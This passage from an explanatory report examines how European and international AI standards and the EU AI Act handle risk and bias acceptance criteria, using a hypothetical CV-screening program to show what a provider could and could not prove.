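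| IEEE 7003 | A process for finding and documenting bias | None prescribed | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Whether neural networks keep working when their inputs change | Yes, many | No |

TR 24027 comes closest to a test for the CV program, since it describes measures based on selection rates and on error rates. But it does not specify which to use, although they lead to opposite conclusions about the program. Some of these documents have a lower status than a standard. CEN and CENELEC have adopted TS 12791, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, points out that it is only a technical specification.

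A list of metrics also doesn't prevent a developer from choosing an unsuitable one. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that picks safe videos for children, which needs high precision, with a camera system that detects shoplifters, for which the share of thieves caught may matter more. TR 24029-1 lists both metrics, so a developer who picked the wrong one could still say that it came from the document.

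*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that general AI standards cannot contain limits that suit every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose disease. The paper proposes that general standards define the methods and the form of the evidence, and that separate "profiles" set the numerical limits for each sector. A hiring profile could then specify which of the three rules in the first table applies.

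### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known of these documents, partly because certification bodies already sell audits against it. It requires an organisation to assess how its systems may affect people. But the certificate covers the management system, so a company could hold one whether its CV program had a ratio of 0.95 or 0.40, as long as it followed its own procedures.

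The European Commission considered whether the standard could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It decided the standard was unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and in how they define risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

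Testing a system can also reveal faults that its documentation doesn't show. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to a program that reads emotions from faces, taken from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. At first, the data contained too little information about race and age to show whether the program worked equally well for everyone. The team then rebuilt the program with better-labelled data, and testing during this work revealed uneven performance and gaps in the documentation. The improved version met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of its six dimensions that the team examined.

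This is good evidence that a checklist requiring tests can improve a system, but weaker evidence that the final verdict was right, because the same team improved and assessed the program. Autischer and colleagues accept that neither the questionnaire nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes compliance with the Act.

### How the AI Act relies on standards

The EU AI Act treats programs that screen job applications as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to reduce them. The provider should first try to remove a risk through design, then control what remains, and then inform and train users. For a program that screens CVs, that might mean retraining it without past managers' reviews, having recruiters check a sample of rejections, and warning employers that it may misjudge applicants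 with career breaks. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must then be "acceptable".

Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify these metrics or thresholds, so the provider has to choose them before testing. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, leaves these choices equally open, as Tamponi and colleagues complain.

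Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. These are European standards that give those who follow them a presumption of legal compliance once the Commission has cited them in the EU's Official Journal. According to Bisconti and Galisai, a provider can then point to a shared method that the Commission has already evaluated, instead of defending its own method in detail. The legal duty remains, so an authority can still show that a system breaks the law.

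The wording of the Act limits how far standards can become product tests. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 obligations, which four AI engineers and researchers then sorted. Most obligations required a process or a document, such as including the provider's contact details in the instructions, and only a minority dealt directly with a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Lawyers might have sorted some items differently, but if the pattern is right, a standard that follows the Act closely will mostly specify processes and documents.

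### The draft standard on risk

The draft that supports Article 9 is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228. It covers the whole life of a system and asks the provider to:

1. Set criteria for which risks are acceptable.
2. Identify hazards and trace how each could lead to harm.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
4. Compare each risk with the criteria and reduce it where necessary.
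5. Judge the remaining risks, first one by one and then overall.
6. Collect information once the system is in use, and act on it.

The provider keeps the results in a risk management file. The document expressly excludes risks to the organisation, unlike NIST's draft on enterprise risk, so the applicants' losses count even if they don't lead to a lawsuit.

The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. It defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, which could come from observation, measurement or a test. A company could adopt the criterion "an impact ratio of at least 0.65", and anyone could check that a ratio of 0.70 meets it. But no measurement of the program can show that 0.65 is the right threshold. An annex discusses evidence for such criteria, but it is informative, meaning it contains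 guidance and no requirements.

Some mature fields also leave the limit to the manufacturer. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, does this, and the AI draft takes the term "risk management file" from it. But device makers can draw on clinical data and on limits in other standards, such as the limit on leakage current. The provider of a CV program has no such limits to use, and has to judge the overall risk without a common unit for discrimination and leaks of health details.

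The Commission may object to parts of the draft. It plans to review finished standards against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". Under the checklist, requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The draft has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, and it lets each provider set its own criteria. CEN and CENELEC could reply that Article 9 itself requires a management process, which a standard about the product alone would not cover.

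### The draft standard on bias

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) singles out another draft standard, prEN 18283, as critical for recruitment software. It will define "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. The draft covers bias in data, including data used only for testing, and bias from design choices.

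The abstract includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) according to their own specification. If the company specifies equal miss rates, the gap in selection rates may not count as unwanted. An applicant from group B might want something else but does not write the specification. The abstract adds that this applies "in the context of the AI Act", so the final text may limit what the company can specify.

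### Why the standards are late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Part of the reason is technical. Bisconti and Galisai note that a standard needs methods that give different laboratories consistent results, while an AI model can give different outputs for the same input. They suggest redefining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property. For the CV program, the scores of individual CVs could vary between runs, but the impact ratio should stay within a stated range, which someone would have to set.

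About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found faults in their level of detail, structure and scope, and in how the standards fitted together. The risk draft then changed scope. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

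CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up, and their Technical Board took two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the work (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025). Nannini and colleagues report that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the public comment stage, and that CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish by the end of 2026. That leaves little time for the risk standard. Finland's consultation on it ran from May to July (SFS, 2026), but Germany's closed only on 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The bias draft had not reached public comment in early 2026, though a version dated 2026 now appears on the project page for DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*. In October, all but one of the standards were still under development, according to the Parliament's briefing.

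The exception is EN 18286, on quality management, which came out in October 2026. This first standard describes how a provider should run its organisation, so it contains no test of a product. A published standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed the standard as "Not Harmonized" after a vote on the text closed in June.

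EU legislators responded to the delay by moving the deadlines. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties were to apply from | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
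| AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law's changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also agree that the delay only buys time, since another 16 months will not by themselves define "acceptable".

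### What is new about rights

European product standards have long dealt with physical injuries such as burns, electric shocks and crushed fingers. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) conceded that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards. It had asked CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on rights, and groups such as Equinet, a network of equality bodies, had joined the work.

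Assessors' first difficulty is recognising the harm. A burn is an injury whatever the manufacturer's reasons were, but rejecting an applicant who lacks an accounting qualification may be lawful or unlawful, depending on the job. The assessor therefore needs a legal judgment before counting any harms.

The people at risk are also harder to reach. Someone who buys a toaster can report a fault, but employers buy CV-screening programs, and the people at risk are the applicants. An assessor who consulted only customers would hear from employers, who are satisfied if the program saves them time.

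Protection of fundamental rights also varies between countries, and part of the draft's annex on those rights covers this variation. If the draft becomes a European standard, national bodies in 34 countries must adopt it, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU. These countries can share one limit for electrical leakage current because current affects the human heart in the same way everywhere, but their rules on what an employer may ask a job applicant differ.

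The draft shows how such differences affect counting. It uses the Act's definition of "serious incident", which includes deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider can count deaths within days, but if it counts only the breaches that courts have confirmed, it may record none for years. If it counts every alleged breach, it will record too many.

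### Who should decide what is acceptable?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their experts are not elected. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group argued that the people who write harmonised standards should work publicly, because the EU's highest court has ruled that these standards form part of EU law. It also said that a few large companies dominate the work.

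Outsiders find it hard to check that claim. The code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings limits what participants may reveal about each other's affiliations, and even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent consultant may have industry clients, and the complainants had asked for that information. The survey also doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission answered that industry expertise is necessary and that companies are the main users of the standards.

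The Commission also pointed to safeguards. It reviews each standard before citing it, and national governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. In its decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission's review is meaningful but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency.

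More openness would not settle whether a technical committee should decide how much interference with a right is acceptable. Supporters of standards can reply that the committee need only set the procedure, such as how to identify the groups affected and what records to keep. Engineers are well placed to write a reproducible test, and the limit can be left to legislators, who are accountable to voters.

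The risk draft follows only the first half of this plan. It leaves the limit open, but the Act defines it only as "acceptable", so the provider sets the limit and has a commercial interest in where it falls. Authorities and courts can overrule the provider, usually after the system is in use. Sector profiles would help providers, but if standards bodies wrote them, a committee would again choose the limit.

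Article 41 of the Act provides a more legitimate route by letting the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission said in its reply that it was not planning any at that stage, although it might issue guidance, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications could require reports on every hiring system to include the same counts, even if legislators were not ready to choose a minimum ratio.

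### The code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the Parliament's briefing, signing it gives no presumption of compliance.

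Under the Code, developers of the most powerful models should analyse risks such as large cyber attacks and loss of control using "state-of-the-art" risk modelling, but the Code does not specify which methods qualify. The draft risk standard for high-risk systems uses a similar phrase to mean generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. Under that definition, a developer could argue that no method of modelling AI disasters is generally accepted yet, and use a simple one. If the phrase means the most advanced method available, the developer might have to build simulations like those of Murray and colleagues.

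Signatories to the Code also define their own levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. One developer could therefore follow the Code with an estimate in dollars a year, and another with a list of dangerous abilities. The Commission's AI Office can question either report but could not use the two to rank the models.

### What the CV-screening company could prove

The Article 9 duties fall on the provider, so a company that bought its hiring program from a vendor would rely mainly on the vendor's conformity. Suppose instead that the company built the program itself, the risk and bias standards are finished, and the Commission has cited them. The Act lets providers of hiring systems assess their own conformity, so no outside body has to check the result before the program goes into use.

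The company could prove that it chose its metrics and limits before testing, examined the program for bias, compared the results with those limits, and planned to monitor the program in use. An authority that asked for the file could see the 0.70 ratio and the company's reasons for accepting it, which is more than an outsider can demand under the NIST framework. The company would also find it hard to change its limit unnoticed after a bad result.

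Conformity would also give the company a presumption that it had met the parts of the Act that the standards cover, but no such protection under discrimination law. A rejected applicant from group B could still argue that the program puts the group at a disadvantage, and the company would have to show that its selection criteria served a legitimate aim and were appropriate and necessary. The company's file might help if it had checked that the criteria predict job performance, but might hurt if the file showed that the company had known about the 240 missing interviews and set its limit at 0.65.
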